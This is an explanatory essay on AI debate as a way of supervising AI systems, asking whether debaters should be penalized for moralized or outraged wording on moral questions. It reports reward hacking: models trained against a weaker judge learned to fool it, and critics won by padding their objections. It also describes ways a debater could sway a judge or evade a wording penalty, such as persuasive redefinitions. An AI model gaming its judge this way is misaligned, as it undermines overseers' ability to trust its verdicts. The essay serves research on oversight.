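# Should moral language be penalized in AI debates about moral questions?

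## What it means to penalize moral language in a debate

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than the people checking their work. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. Developers can use debate to check a single answer or to train a model. In training, the winner earns a reward, so the model gradually learns to argue in whatever way wins.

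A judge may side with the angrier argument instead of the better one. One proposed remedy is to mark debaters down for moralized or outraged language. This would do little harm in a debate about chemistry. The proposal is harder to assess when the question is moral, because words such as "cruel" or "unjust" may be part of the right answer.

### How a debate runs

Irving, Christiano and Amodei at OpenAI described the original debate game in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two agents see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the whole exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, and each is trained to maximize its chance of winning.

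Their example is a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to research every beach and flight, because if both debaters are good, the one line of argument they chose is evidence about how all the others would have gone.

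The method rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a false story consistent against an equally able honest opponent, who needs to find only one flaw that the judge can check. Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical question and offered some early support from a toy experiment, in which an image classifier had to identify a handwritten digit from six visible pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing which pixels to reveal.

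Irving and colleagues also argued theoretically that, with perfect debaters, a judge capable only of quick checks can settle any problem in a very large class called PSPACE. The proof assumes that the judge gets the last small check right, which is easy to arrange for arithmetic or Go. In a moral debate, the last check may be whether something is unfair, and nobody can guarantee that the judge will answer that correctly. They remarked that one could believe debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions.

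For training, the verdict has to become a number. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, had a judge model vote eight times on each debate and paid each side its share of the votes. If six votes went to the debater who proposed a solution, that debater received 0.75 and its critic 0.25. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, that is, training in which an AI judge supplies the reward.)

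### How well it works when the answer is known

As of late 2026, results on factual questions are encouraging for human judges and mixed for AI judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 before and after an AI debate, and the judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. When people instead heard from a single AI adviser, which argued for one side and was right about half the time, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

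Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used less familiar scientific and technical topics and made sure that roughly half of the judges began with a mistaken general belief. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, and a single adviser again gave no improvement. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

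Part of the explanation may be how the judge treats what it reads. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate on programming and logic problems helped a weaker AI judge in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. They acknowledge that five pairings is a small sample.

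The training results of Kenton and colleagues bear most directly on penalties. When they trained a model on mathematics to satisfy a weaker judge without an opponent, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it had learned to fool the judge. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer, but only once they limited the length of the critic's speeches. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favored longer objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that "hacking the judge is probably the default result" unless developers restrict the players somehow.

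Length is probably not the only weakness. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, moved human verdicts by 8.6 percentage points with devices such as jargon and padding. Making debaters tell the truth is not enough either, because the framing of truthful evidence can shape how a judge interprets it (*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, 2026). So restrictions on how debaters speak are an ordinary part of making debate work, and a penalty on moral language would be another such restriction.

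### Moral questions have no answer key

Each of those figures depends on somebody knowing the right answer. A moral question is one whose answer is itself a moral judgment, such as whether an act is permissible, so the experimenter has no answer key for scoring the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, ran debates on moral dilemmas and other contested questions. They could count who won but could not compute the judge's accuracy, because neither the judge nor the debaters nor the researchers had a correct answer.

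We can still check debates for some biases without knowing the right answer. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, gave the example of a debate over whether to interview a job applicant. People may not know whether the applicant deserves the interview, but most agree that the answer shouldn't depend on whether the name on the résumé sounds Black or white. Carro and colleagues found in their 2025 experiments that the debater who spoke second had a significant advantage, which is a bias whichever side was right.

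Moral wording is harder to test this way. Everyone agrees that speaking order is irrelevant to whether an act is wrong, but people dispute whether the word "cruel" is irrelevant. An experiment that shows the word changes verdicts doesn't settle whether it should change them.

### A vaccine trial in a care home

In a hypothetical debate, the motion is that a hospital may give an untested vaccine to care-home residents who cannot consent. Both debaters accept the forecast that three residents will die and that the vaccine will go on to save 300 lives in the wider population. They can still disagree about whether the hospital may give the residents the vaccine.

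The debater in favour will probably argue from consequentialism, which judges an act by how good or bad its results are. Saving 300 lives and losing three leaves 297 more people alive. If nothing else important depends on the choice, the hospital may go ahead on this view, and on stricter versions of the theory it must.

The debater against will probably offer a deontological argument, which judges an act by duties, rights or prohibitions that hold even when breaking them would bring better results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) discusses a standard case called Transplant, in which a surgeon could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five who are dying. Killing the patient would save more lives than it takes, but almost everyone condemns it. One explanation is that people have a right not to be used merely as a means to other people's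 benefit without their consent. The care-home trial seems to violate that right, since the hospital saves 300 lives by using the residents' bodies.

The two kinds of argument don't correspond perfectly to the two sides of the motion. Some consequentialists count a violated right as a bad result. Others assess general rules instead of single acts, and might oppose the trial because a rule that lets hospitals experiment on people who can't refuse would do more harm than good over time. Still, the simplest argument for the trial, that its benefits outweigh its harms, needs different words from the simplest argument against it, that it is forbidden regardless of the benefits.

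### Moralized, outraged and neutral wording

Moralized wording, such as "wrong", "duty", "betrayal" or "cruel", states or implies a moral judgment, as in "The hospital is breaching its duty to the residents." Outrage language is moralized wording that also expresses or invites anger at a wrongdoer, as in "These doctors are preying on the helpless and should be ashamed." Neutral wording describes acts and effects without a moral judgment, as in "Three residents will die."

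Researchers who study social media often draw such lines with word lists. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, for instance, counts a word as "moral-emotional", a category close to outrage language, if it appears in both a moral dictionary and an emotional dictionary. But word lists are imprecise. For *The Moralization Corpus*, Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) collected German passages that each contained at least one word from a list of morality-indicating terms. Annotators then decide which passages were moralizing, defined narrowly as invoking moral values to support a demand. An attack on a mayor for keeping silent about child poverty qualified, but a description of researchers gathering data on child poverty did not. Outside the specially reviewed test set, only 18% of the passages qualified, so most of the moral vocabulary was descriptive.

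The debater against the vaccine trial might say "This exploits people who cannot refuse" or "Participants are enrolled without consent." The second sentence is accurate, and a judge could easily take it for a calmer version of the first, but it makes a smaller claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them, using their vulnerability for one's own benefit. So "exploits" means that somebody gains from the residents' vulnerability and that the gain is unfair. "Enrolled without consent" conveys neither point. It would also be true of an unconscious crash victim whose doctors try an experimental drug because it is the patient's best chance of survival, even though nobody is taking advantage of that patient.

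The neutral sentence also omits that the residents could not refuse. People whom the hospital forgot to ask are enrolled without consent too, but they can object and walk out. "Participants" also suggests that the residents are taking part in something, though they may not know that a trial is going on.

A more careful speaker could convey most of this in neutral wording: "The hospital will test the vaccine on residents who are unable to refuse, and most of the benefit will go to other people." This sentence still doesn't say that the testing is unfair, which is the kind of moral judgment the motion requires. But "exploits" asserts the unfairness without giving any reason for it. The verb also doesn't always condemn, since a chess player can exploit a weakness in an opponent's defence and do nothing wrong. Because the word both describes and evaluates (philosophers call such words thick terms),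 judges may accept the evaluation because they accept the description.

### Three forms a penalty could take

A penalty here is any rule that lowers a debater's chance of winning, or its reward, because of its wording. The idea of restricting debaters' style is nearly as old as AI debate. Irving and Askell asked whether people might judge better when debaters keep to "calm, factual statements" and worse when debates are designed to trigger strong emotions. They said the opposite could also be true and left the question to experiment.

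The simplest version is an instruction to the judge to give moralized wording no weight. It has loose precedents in Irving and Askell, who noted that experimenters can tell a judge to penalize departures from a set format, and in Irving and colleagues, who suggested telling judges to punish misleading behaviour once the other debater has exposed it. The second rule is milder than a flat discount on moral words, because the opponent has to show a fault before the judge acts. An instruction also depends on the judge's ability to set aside a word after reading it, and it doesn't specify how much to discount. Given "This exploits people who cannot refuse", an obedient judge might ignore only the verb "exploits" or disregard the whole sentence.

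Developers could instead deduct from the debater's reward. Kenton and colleagues did this for length, taking off an amount proportional to the number of words over the limit. A deduction for moral language could work the same way. A debater with a share *r* of the judge's votes would receive

*r* − *λm*

where *m* is the amount of moralized wording that some detector finds in its speeches and *λ* is the price per unit. Training would then favour a moral word only if the word gained more in votes than it cost. Suppose "exploits" would lift the debater's share from 0.50 to 0.55, and the deduction is 0.10. The debater learns to drop the word, and it learns this whether or not the hospital is exploiting anyone.

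Kenton and colleagues report a similar drawback to the length limits, which stopped critics from making arguments with enough nuance, even where more detail could plausibly have helped the judge. A deduction for moral language would also need a dependable detector. Becker and colleagues employed two annotators with backgrounds in linguistics, whose agreement on whether a passage was moralizing scored 0.71, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. That is respectable for such a subjective task, but for a fair number of passages, a debater's reward would still depend on who had trained the detector. A detector that only counted moral words would do worse, because it would flag the researchers' sentence about child poverty as well as the attack on the mayor.

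The third form of penalty is to rewrite each speech in neutral wording before the judge reads it. Liu and colleagues did something like the reverse to study jargon. They held the planned arguments fixed and had a model regenerate one side's speeches in a more technical style. Rewriting counts as a penalty because the debater loses any votes its own words would have won. Unlike the other two forms, it ensures that the judge can't be swayed by the wording it removes. But the rewriting model has to interpret the speech. If it turns "This exploits people who cannot refuse" into "Participants are enrolled without consent", it removes part of an argument. The judge can't see that anything is missing, and the opposing debater has no reason to mention it.

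Defenders of a general penalty would apply it even to moral questions, because they expect judges to decide better when the facts and reasons are in neutral wording. Opponents of any penalty answer that a complete answer to a moral question includes moral words, so a penalty rewards debaters for leaving the answer incomplete. Supporters of a selective penalty would penalize only moral language that goes beyond what the debater's facts and reasons support.

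## The case for penalizing moral language even on moral questions

Someone can want debaters to avoid moral language and still think that moral questions matter and have answers. On this view, the judge's job is to decide whether the hospital's conduct is cruel or unjust, and a debater who calls it that first is asking the judge to accept the conclusion before hearing the argument for it.

### Bentham on loaded names

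This worry goes back at least to Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded modern utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is whichever produces the most happiness. In *A Table of the Springs of Action* (1817), he listed fourteen kinds of human desire and sorted the names for each into those that praise it (eulogistic), those that blame it (dyslogistic), and neutral ones. He found many blaming names for nearly all fourteen, but many praising names only for a few, such as goodwill and concern for reputation, that other people benefit from encouraging. For about half of the desires, he could find no single neutral word.

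Bentham's explanation was self-interest. People seldom mention a motive, he thought, unless they want their listeners to approve or disapprove of it. His main example was money. People who gain when a rich man spends use flattering words for spending and harsh ones for saving, and people who gain when he saves do the reverse. The desire to get rich has so many bad names that its defenders borrow a good one. They call it "industry", because getting rich usually takes work, and the word gives the desire "a sort of letter of recommendation".

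In *The Book of Fallacies* (1824), Bentham classed the use of names that imply approval or disapproval as a way of begging the question, or assuming what one is supposed to prove. An opponent of reform would sound foolish condemning an "improvement". But "innovation" in Bentham's day suggested something new and bad, so the opponent could call the reform an innovation and never explain what harm it would do.

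Courts sometimes act on the same concern. In 2021 Kyle Rittenhouse stood trial in Wisconsin for shooting three men during a night of unrest, and pleaded self-defence. The judge barred prosecutors from calling the men "victims", since the jury had yet to decide whether Rittenhouse had wronged them. He also said the defence could call them rioters or looters if the evidence supported it, and many people thought the two rulings were lopsided. A rule against loaded names has to cover both sides. In the vaccine debate, it would have to stop the debater in favour from calling the trial "a gift to the community" and the debater against from calling it "exploitation".

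Bertrand Russell extended Bentham's advice from motives to moral questions in general. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Viewpoints* (2026), he wrote that anyone who wants to think clearly about ethics should notice that almost every word of blame has a synonym that praises, and should get into the habit of using words that neither praise nor blame.

An AI debater is an extreme case of Bentham's interested speaker. A person who calls the trial exploitation may be trying to impress an audience (philosophers call this moral grandstanding), but may also believe the claim and may feel embarrassed if it proves false. A debater rewarded only for votes has the same incentive to say "exploits" whether or not the hospital is exploiting anyone, and its opponent has an incentive to match it. If moral words win votes, as length did for the critics that Kenton and colleagues trained, we should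 expect training to produce more of them. A penalty could stop the escalation on both sides.

All this assumes that loaded names sway judges, which needs to be tested by experiment. According to Charnock's *Bentham on rhetoric*, Bentham insisted that only weak-minded and ignorant people were likely to fall for such fallacies. His view offers little reassurance here, because developers want to use debate when the judge knows less than the debaters.

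### How a word can change an attitude without giving a reason

In "The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms" (1937), the American philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished a word's descriptive meaning, roughly the information it conveys, from its emotive meaning, its tendency to produce feelings in people because of how speakers have used it in the past. "Innovation," for example, still means something new, but most people now hear it as praise, whereas in 1824 it could put listeners off. A listener swayed either way by the word is responding partly to its history and not to the merits of the proposal.

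Stevenson thought moral words were especially rich in emotive meaning. In *Ethics and Language* (1944), he suggested that "This is wrong" means, as a first approximation, "I disapprove of this; do so as well." On this reading, a speaker who calls something wrong reports disapproval and urges the listener to share it, but doesn't thereby give a reason to share it.

Stevenson also distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. The two debaters in the vaccine case accept the same forecast but favour different choices. A debater can try to change the judge's attitude by changing the judge's beliefs, for instance by showing that the residents' families objected. A debater can also work on the attitude directly, through the emotional force of words, which Stevenson called persuasion in a narrow sense of the term. A penalty on moralized wording is meant to block the second method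 and still allow the first.

Closing it off completely would be difficult because of what Stevenson called persuasive definitions, in his 1938 paper "Persuasive Definitions". A speaker gives a familiar word a new descriptive meaning but keeps its emotive meaning, so people's approval or disapproval moves to a new object. In his example, a community admires "culture", meaning being well read and knowing the arts. Someone then announces that *true* culture is imaginative sensitivity, and people begin to admire that instead.

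The debater in favour of the vaccine trial could redefine "consent" in this way: "True consent isn't a signature. It is what a reasonable person would agree to, and a reasonable person would agree to help save 300 lives." A judge who hears this may keep approving of consent without noticing that the new definition removes the residents' power to refuse, which was the main reason to value consent. The argument contains no angry language, so a detector that searched for words such as "cruel" would miss it. A penalty based on Stevenson's account would therefore need a detector that also catches redefinitions.

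Stevenson thought some moral disagreements might survive agreement on all the facts, and he didn't object to persuasion in itself. A defender of the penalty can accept his account of how moral words work and still reject his tolerance of persuasion in AI debates. If reasons can't settle a debate, something else will decide the verdict. The defender would prefer that to be the judge's own considered attitudes rather than feelings produced by the better-trained debater.

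### Greene on rights that end the argument

Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher at Harvard, makes a related argument about rights in *Moral Tribes* (2013). He compares moral thinking to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are gut reactions, which work well for everyday cooperation within a group but badly in disputes between groups whose gut reactions differ. For those disputes Greene recommends the manual mode, by which he means working out how each option would affect people's lives.

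Talk of rights, he argues, gets in the way of this. A person who feels strongly that something is out of bounds can say it violates a right, which makes the feeling look like the perception of a fact. Since a right is supposed to outweigh ordinary costs and benefits, the speaker doesn't have to discuss those. Greene's rule for disputes like the one over abortion is that "Rights are not for making arguments; they're for ending arguments." In that dispute, one side asserts a right to life and the other a right to choose, and they have no agreed method for finding out which right exists or which is stronger.

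Greene makes an exception for disputes that are already over. He thinks it is fine to say that slavery violates fundamental rights, and he doesn't want anyone to reopen the question by weighing its harms and benefits. In settled cases, rights language is meant to end the argument, and it protects a moral achievement from people who would like to undo it.

In AI debate, Greene's position would support a penalty only on unsettled questions, so somebody would have to sort the motions beforehand. The care-home trial shows how hard this could be. The Nuremberg Code, which American judges set out in 1947 at the trial of Nazi doctors, begins by stating that the subject's voluntary consent is "absolutely essential". If that settled the matter, the debater against the trial could appeal to the residents' rights without penalty. The debater in favour might reply that the later Declaration of Helsinki,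 the World Medical Association's principles for medical research, sometimes allows researchers to enrol people who can't consent if a legal representative agrees. But where those people are unlikely to benefit, the Declaration also requires that the risk be minimal, and three forecast deaths are hardly a minimal risk. There is a good case, then, that Greene's exception for settled questions covers this motion. A developer who had classified it as unsettled would have taken a side on part of the question before the debate began.

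Greene also probably overstates how often appeals to rights end inquiry. Courts argue constantly about the limits of free speech, and the two documents on medical research are an argument about the limits of consent. His complaint is strongest against a speaker who asserts a right but refuses to explain it.

### Would people be better off without moral talk?

Greene would limit the use of one kind of moral language, but moral abolitionists would give up all of it. They usually start from moral error theory, which J. L. Mackie defended in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). On this theory, people who call an act wrong mean that, as a matter of objective fact, everyone must not do it, whatever anyone wants. Error theorists think there are no such facts, so the claim is false.

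Error theory leaves open whether moral talk is useful. The philosopher Ian Hinckfuss argued in *The Moral Society* (1987) that it does more harm than good, partly because it helps elites keep power and partly because it makes conflicts harder to resolve. Richard Garner made a similar case in *Beyond Morality* (1994). Two neighbours who want different things can bargain, but once each believes that morality is on their side, compromise looks like giving in to wrongdoing. Abolitionists such as Hinckfuss and Garner would rather people said what they want, what they fear and what they would accept.

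Other error theorists reply that this throws away too much. Richard Joyce, in *The Myth of Morality* (2001), recommends keeping moral talk as a useful fiction. In one example, someone who is trying to get fit thinks "I must do 50 sit-ups". Doing 49 would work nearly as well, but a person who dwells on that will soon be doing 20. Thinking of an act as simply forbidden can help people resist temptation in the same way. Jonas Olson, in *Moral Error Theory* (2014), would keep ordinary moral belief as well as moral talk. Olson thinks people can set their philosophical doubts aside in daily life, much as someone can be frightened by a film while knowing that it is only a film. He also thinks moral beliefs help people cooperate and keep their commitments.

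A defender of the penalty can accept nearly everything in these replies. Joyce and Olson describe benefits to people governing their own conduct. A judge reading a debate about a vaccine trial doesn't have to resist a temptation or keep any promise except the promise to judge carefully. A defender can therefore consistently want moral language in family life and politics but much less of it in the debates a judge reads.

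But abolitionism fits poorly with the case for the penalty. The abolitionists' best practical argument is about compromise, which AI debaters aren't looking for. A strict abolitionist would also object to the motion itself, because whether the hospital *may* run the trial is a moral question. They would want to replace it with something like "Knowing all this, do we want hospitals to do it?" Supporters of the penalty want the judge to answer the original question. Their case requires only that moral language be a poor way to reach the answer, whether or not it is false.

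### Does the case depend on consequentialism?

Bentham and Greene are both utilitarians, so there is some reason to suspect that their advice simply excludes their opponents' vocabulary. Bentham thought motives were good or bad only because of their effects, and in one section of the *Table* he argues against calling any kind of motive good or bad in itself. If that is right, a judge who has a full list of the effects loses nothing when the debaters avoid "cruel". Similarly, anyone who agrees with Greene that claims about unsettled rights are mostly disguised feelings gives up little by following his advice. But a deontologist thinks that some rights are real and that the list of effects leaves them out.

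Immanuel Kant, the most famous deontologist, was one of the harshest critics of rhetoric. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), he complained that oratory moves people like machines to a judgment that loses its weight when they reflect on it calmly. He thought that using people's weaknesses for one's own purposes deserved no respect, even when those purposes were good. His argument supports a penalty as a way of treating the judge as someone who can reason, regardless of whether it improves results.

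Deontologists also have practical reasons to want the other side to restrain its language. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart accused people of "rule worship" when they follow a moral rule even though breaking it would do more good. Calling this worship begs the question as much as "innovation" did, because it assumes that the rule has no authority of its own. In the care-home debate, the debater defending the trial could say that its opponents would "sacrifice 300 people to a slogan", and a deontologist would be glad to see that phrase penalized.

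The case depends much more on consequentialism when the penalty covers plain words such as "duty" and "right". The sentence "People have a right not to be used for others' benefit without their consent" is itself a premise, rather than a loaded name for some other premise. A debater who can't say it, or who loses reward for saying it, has lost part of the argument, and that loss is acceptable only if Greene is correct about rights. A version that a Kantian could accept would therefore have to let each debater state a moral principle plainly without penalty, and penalize only the accusations and epithets that follow. Even that version might bias verdicts towards consequentialist answers in practice, and this would have to be tested separately from anyone's motives for proposing it.

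### What AI developers already do

Developers already discourage loaded wording when their models talk to the public, though for different reasons. In its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI asked models to avoid subjective terms when they take an objective stance on sensitive topics. On most moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the default was to present laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side.

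In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks whether it is better to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder. The approved reply gives the advantages of each, while the rejected reply recommends adoption and brings up euthanasia in shelters and the practices of puppy mills. OpenAI objected that the rejected reply's "overly moralistic tone" might alienate people with valid reasons for going to a breeder. That reply used hardly any angry words, so OpenAI seems to have objected to its choice of points as much as to its vocabulary.

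OpenAI made an exception for clear moral wrongs. A model asked whether genocide is justified or whether slavery should be legal was to state clearly that these are wrong. Wherever there was no moral ambiguity, it was to answer plainly and avoid false neutrality, but without blanket condemnation or attempts to persuade. This is close to Greene's distinction between settled and unsettled disputes, and borderline cases are just as hard to classify. It isn't obvious, for example, whether OpenAI would have treated a lethal trial on people who can't consent as a clear wrong, like slavery, or as a contested question, like euthanasia.

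The company also built something that resembles the detector a penalty would need. For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, each topic in five versions that ranged from charged liberal to charged conservative wording. One charged question referred to "racist border militarization", and another said that the country was "being invaded". A grader model then penalized answers for five kinds of bias:

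- dismissing the user's viewpoint, for instance by putting the user's words in scare quotes
- escalating, that is, echoing and amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing to engage without a valid reason

Models did well on neutral questions and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. Bias scores run from 0 (best) to 1, and the GPT-5 models of the time scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even OpenAI's reference answers scored above zero.

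OpenAI's published definitions contain no general exception for clear moral wrongs. The fourth item comes closest, since it counts one-sided coverage as bias only where several legitimate viewpoints exist. The definition of escalation has no such limit, so if an answer shared a user's anger about a real atrocity, the grader would have no basis in that definition for excusing it. The reference answers followed the *Model Spec*, however, so its exception may have guided the grader indirectly.

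OpenAI has since revised the *Model Spec*. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), published on October 29, it reorganized the guidance around five values, including honesty and human agency. It retired much of the detailed style guidance, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports, and added a default about following relevant social norms. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compared the old and new versions and found them similar overall in philosophy and practice. The change is still interesting for anyone designing a penalty, because OpenAI is relying less on detailed style rules and more on the model's judgment.

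*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) similarly asks Anthropic's Claude models to prefer neutral to loaded terms on contested political topics. It ties this reticence to questions on which informed people disagree, which implies that it excludes settled moral wrongs. Anthropic has also experimented with training Claude on written character traits, one of which describes the model's role as informing people and not challenging their existing beliefs. The company tests for political bias by comparing how a model handles paired requests on the same topic from opposing viewpoints.

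These practices offer only limited support for a penalty in debate, because the rules are for a model that is advising someone, often with nobody present to contradict it. A debater has an opponent, and its job is to argue for one side. OpenAI recognized this difference in its 2025 *Model Spec*, which had models stay balanced by default but write one-sided arguments on request. The developers' experience does suggest that rules on wording are workable at scale, and that at least one company found it necessary to make an exception for clear moral wrongs.

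### The care-home trial in neutral wording

Under a penalty that a Kantian could accept, the debater against the vaccine trial might say: "The residents can't understand the trial or refuse it. Three of them will probably die. Most of the benefit will go to other people. Nobody should be exposed to a serious risk of death for other people's benefit without agreeing to it." The first three sentences are factual and the last is a moral principle. The speech is longer than "This exploits people who cannot refuse", as Bentham would have predicted, because there are so few neutral words. A developer who also limited the length of speeches would need to allow for that.

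The longer speech gives the opponent more to answer. The debater in favour can say that care-home residents are often at high risk from infection, so the vaccine may benefit them too. It can also ask why parents may agree to risky treatment for children who don't understand it, but relatives may not do the same for residents. The debater against can reply that parents are supposed to choose what is best for the child, while this trial is meant mainly to help strangers. The judge is then thinking about who benefits and who is entitled to decide. An argument over whether "exploits" is a fair word might raise the same questions, but neither side would have to address them.

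Defenders of the penalty can then challenge anyone who thinks the debater needs the word "exploits". Suppose a judge has understood all four sentences and the replies to them, and still thinks the hospital may go ahead. If hearing "exploits" would now change the judge's mind, the word must either point to something the speech left out or sway the judge by its emotive force. The debater should use plain words to add whatever was left out, and the judge is better off without the emotive force.

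The advantage is clearest when the facts change. Suppose that ten years earlier, while they were still well, all the residents had signed statements volunteering for this kind of trial. A debater rewarded in training for saying "exploits" could still say it and defend it by stretching the meaning of "unfair". But if the debater said "They never agreed to this", the opponent could refute it by showing the judge the signatures.

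## The case against any penalty

Opponents of any penalty can argue that the word "exploits" may give a judge something worth having even after a full account of the vaccine trial in plain words, which defenders of the penalty deny. Some philosophers think plain words can't always replace moral ones. Others think a listener isn't always better off calm, because anger can be a correct response to a wrong and may help people notice it.

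None of these philosophers was writing about AI debate, and someone could easily accept the argument about words and reject the argument about anger.

### Words that describe and evaluate at once

The English philosopher Bernard Williams gave thick terms their name in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Thick terms such as "cruel" and "betrayal" convey a good deal about what happened, while thin terms such as "wrong" and "bad" convey almost nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, Williams thought that thick concepts were "guided by the world" and "action-guiding". Whether an act was a betrayal depends on what people did, and if it was one, somebody often has a reason to do something about it.

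A neutral rewrite of a thick term is meant to keep the description and drop the evaluation. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether this is possible.

In a 1958 paper, Philippa Foot argued that anyone who accepts that an act causes offence by indicating a lack of respect cannot consistently deny that it is rude. Calling an act rude condemns it, so a condemnation follows from a plain statement of fact. Many philosophers since David Hume had thought this impossible.

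Foot's argument is only partly useful to opponents of a penalty. If she is right, a debater who says "rude" is drawing a conclusion the facts already require, and penalizing that would be odd. But a judge who heard only the facts could draw the same conclusion, so the judge would lose little if the debater left the word out.

R. M. Hare, who thought moral language worked more like commands than like reports, replied that Foot's reasoning would also justify absurd conclusions. His example was an ethnic slur, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with "lewd". Suppose every overt sexual display is lewd, and to call something lewd is to condemn it. Then anyone who admits a dance is an overt sexual display has to condemn it. Yet many people see nothing wrong with such dances. Hare concluded that the condemnation belongs to the word and doesn't follow from the facts.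 People who don't share the attitude can choose another word, or say "lewd" ironically. He admitted that thick terms rarely have a neutral equivalent in ordinary English, but he thought one was always possible.

Foot's paper already contained an answer of sorts. Someone who dislikes the word "prune" can insist on "dried plum", but the fruit is still a prune. Likewise, refusing to call an act "rude" doesn't show that it wasn't rude.

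### Looking for a neutral description of cruelty

A model that rewrites speeches in neutral wording depends on Hare being right that each thick term has a neutral equivalent that applies to the same acts. John McDowell argued in 1981 that there may be no such equivalent.

McDowell asks us to imagine an outsider in a community that prizes chastity, who doesn't share the ideal and makes no effort to see its appeal. If "chaste" were a neutral description with approval added, the outsider could learn the description from examples and predict which new cases the locals would call chaste. McDowell thought the outsider would fail, because the locals group cases by what matters to someone who cares about chastity. Williams agreed, and added that an anthropologist studying the community would at least have to imagine caring about chastity.

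Margaret Little's examples of cruelty, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Debates about Thick Concepts and Their Significance*, illustrate the difficulty. Kicking a dog is cruel. Teasing a sensitive person or forgetting to invite someone to a party can be cruel. A spinal tap may hurt more than any of these, but the doctor who performs it isn't being cruel.

Cruelty is hard to define in neutral words. "Causing pain" wrongly includes a spinal tap. "Causing pain that does the victim no good" excludes the spinal tap, but includes stepping on someone's foot by accident. "Deliberately causing pain that does the victim no good" excludes the accident, but also excludes cruelty that nobody intended, such as forgetting to invite someone. "Causing pain through a lack of proper concern" might work, but "proper" is a moral word. Philosophers who think every neutral definition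 will fail call cruelty "shapeless" in neutral terms.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, McDowell's argument works only against people who think, like Hare, that the neutral description alone settles which acts a thick term applies to. Someone else could analyse "chaste" as a description plus "morally good" and say that both parts help settle which acts count as chaste. On that view, a debater could replace a thick term with a description and a plain moral word without losing anything. A penalty that also covered plain moral words would still cause a loss.

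The view that thick terms can't be broken up at all also has a drawback. Roberts (2011) argues in *Shapelessness and the Thick* that it commits its defenders to particularism, roughly the view that any general moral principle can have exceptions. The debater against the vaccine trial may not want to accept particularism, because the case against the trial depends on a general principle about consent to serious risks.

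Pekka Väyrynen, who wrote both Stanford articles on thick concepts, thinks shapelessness isn't specific to morality. Nobody can say what all pains have in common, across every creature that feels them, without using the concept of pain, yet "pain" is plausibly a descriptive word. So even if we can't define "cruel" in other terms, that doesn't show that the word contains an evaluation.

This is a good reply to McDowell, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to rewrite debaters' speeches. If no other words pick out the cruel acts, a rewrite that drops "cruel" loses information, whether that information is moral or merely descriptive.

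### Is the condemnation part of the meaning?

Philosophers who draw large conclusions from thick terms such as "cruel" often assume that an evaluation is part of what makes "That was cruel" true or false. Kyle, in *Review of The Lewd, the Rude, and the Nasty*, calls this the Semantic View. Väyrynen, in *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty*, rejects it and explains the evaluation by general norms of conversation. On an account of this kind, most people who bother to call someone chaste approve of chastity, so listeners assume that the speaker does too. Simon Blackburn similarly thought that thick terms are only loaded words and don't express a special class of concepts. Ramírez Calle, in *Between Non-Cognitivism and Realism in Ethics*, describes him as holding that in using thick terms we project our own reactions onto the world.

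If a thick term's evaluation is only implied in conversation, a speaker should be able to cancel it. "Isolde is chaste, whether or not that's a good thing" sounds fine to some people. "What Tom did was rude, but I don't mean anything negative by that" sounds stranger. Researchers in The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* tested sentences of the second kind. Their participants found the evaluation significantly harder to cancel than an ordinary conversational hint, which counts against a simple conversational account. But the results didn't match the Semantic View's prediction either. Kyle's *How Are Thick Terms Evaluative?* defends that view against Väyrynen and argues that many thick concepts, perhaps all, entail an evaluation.

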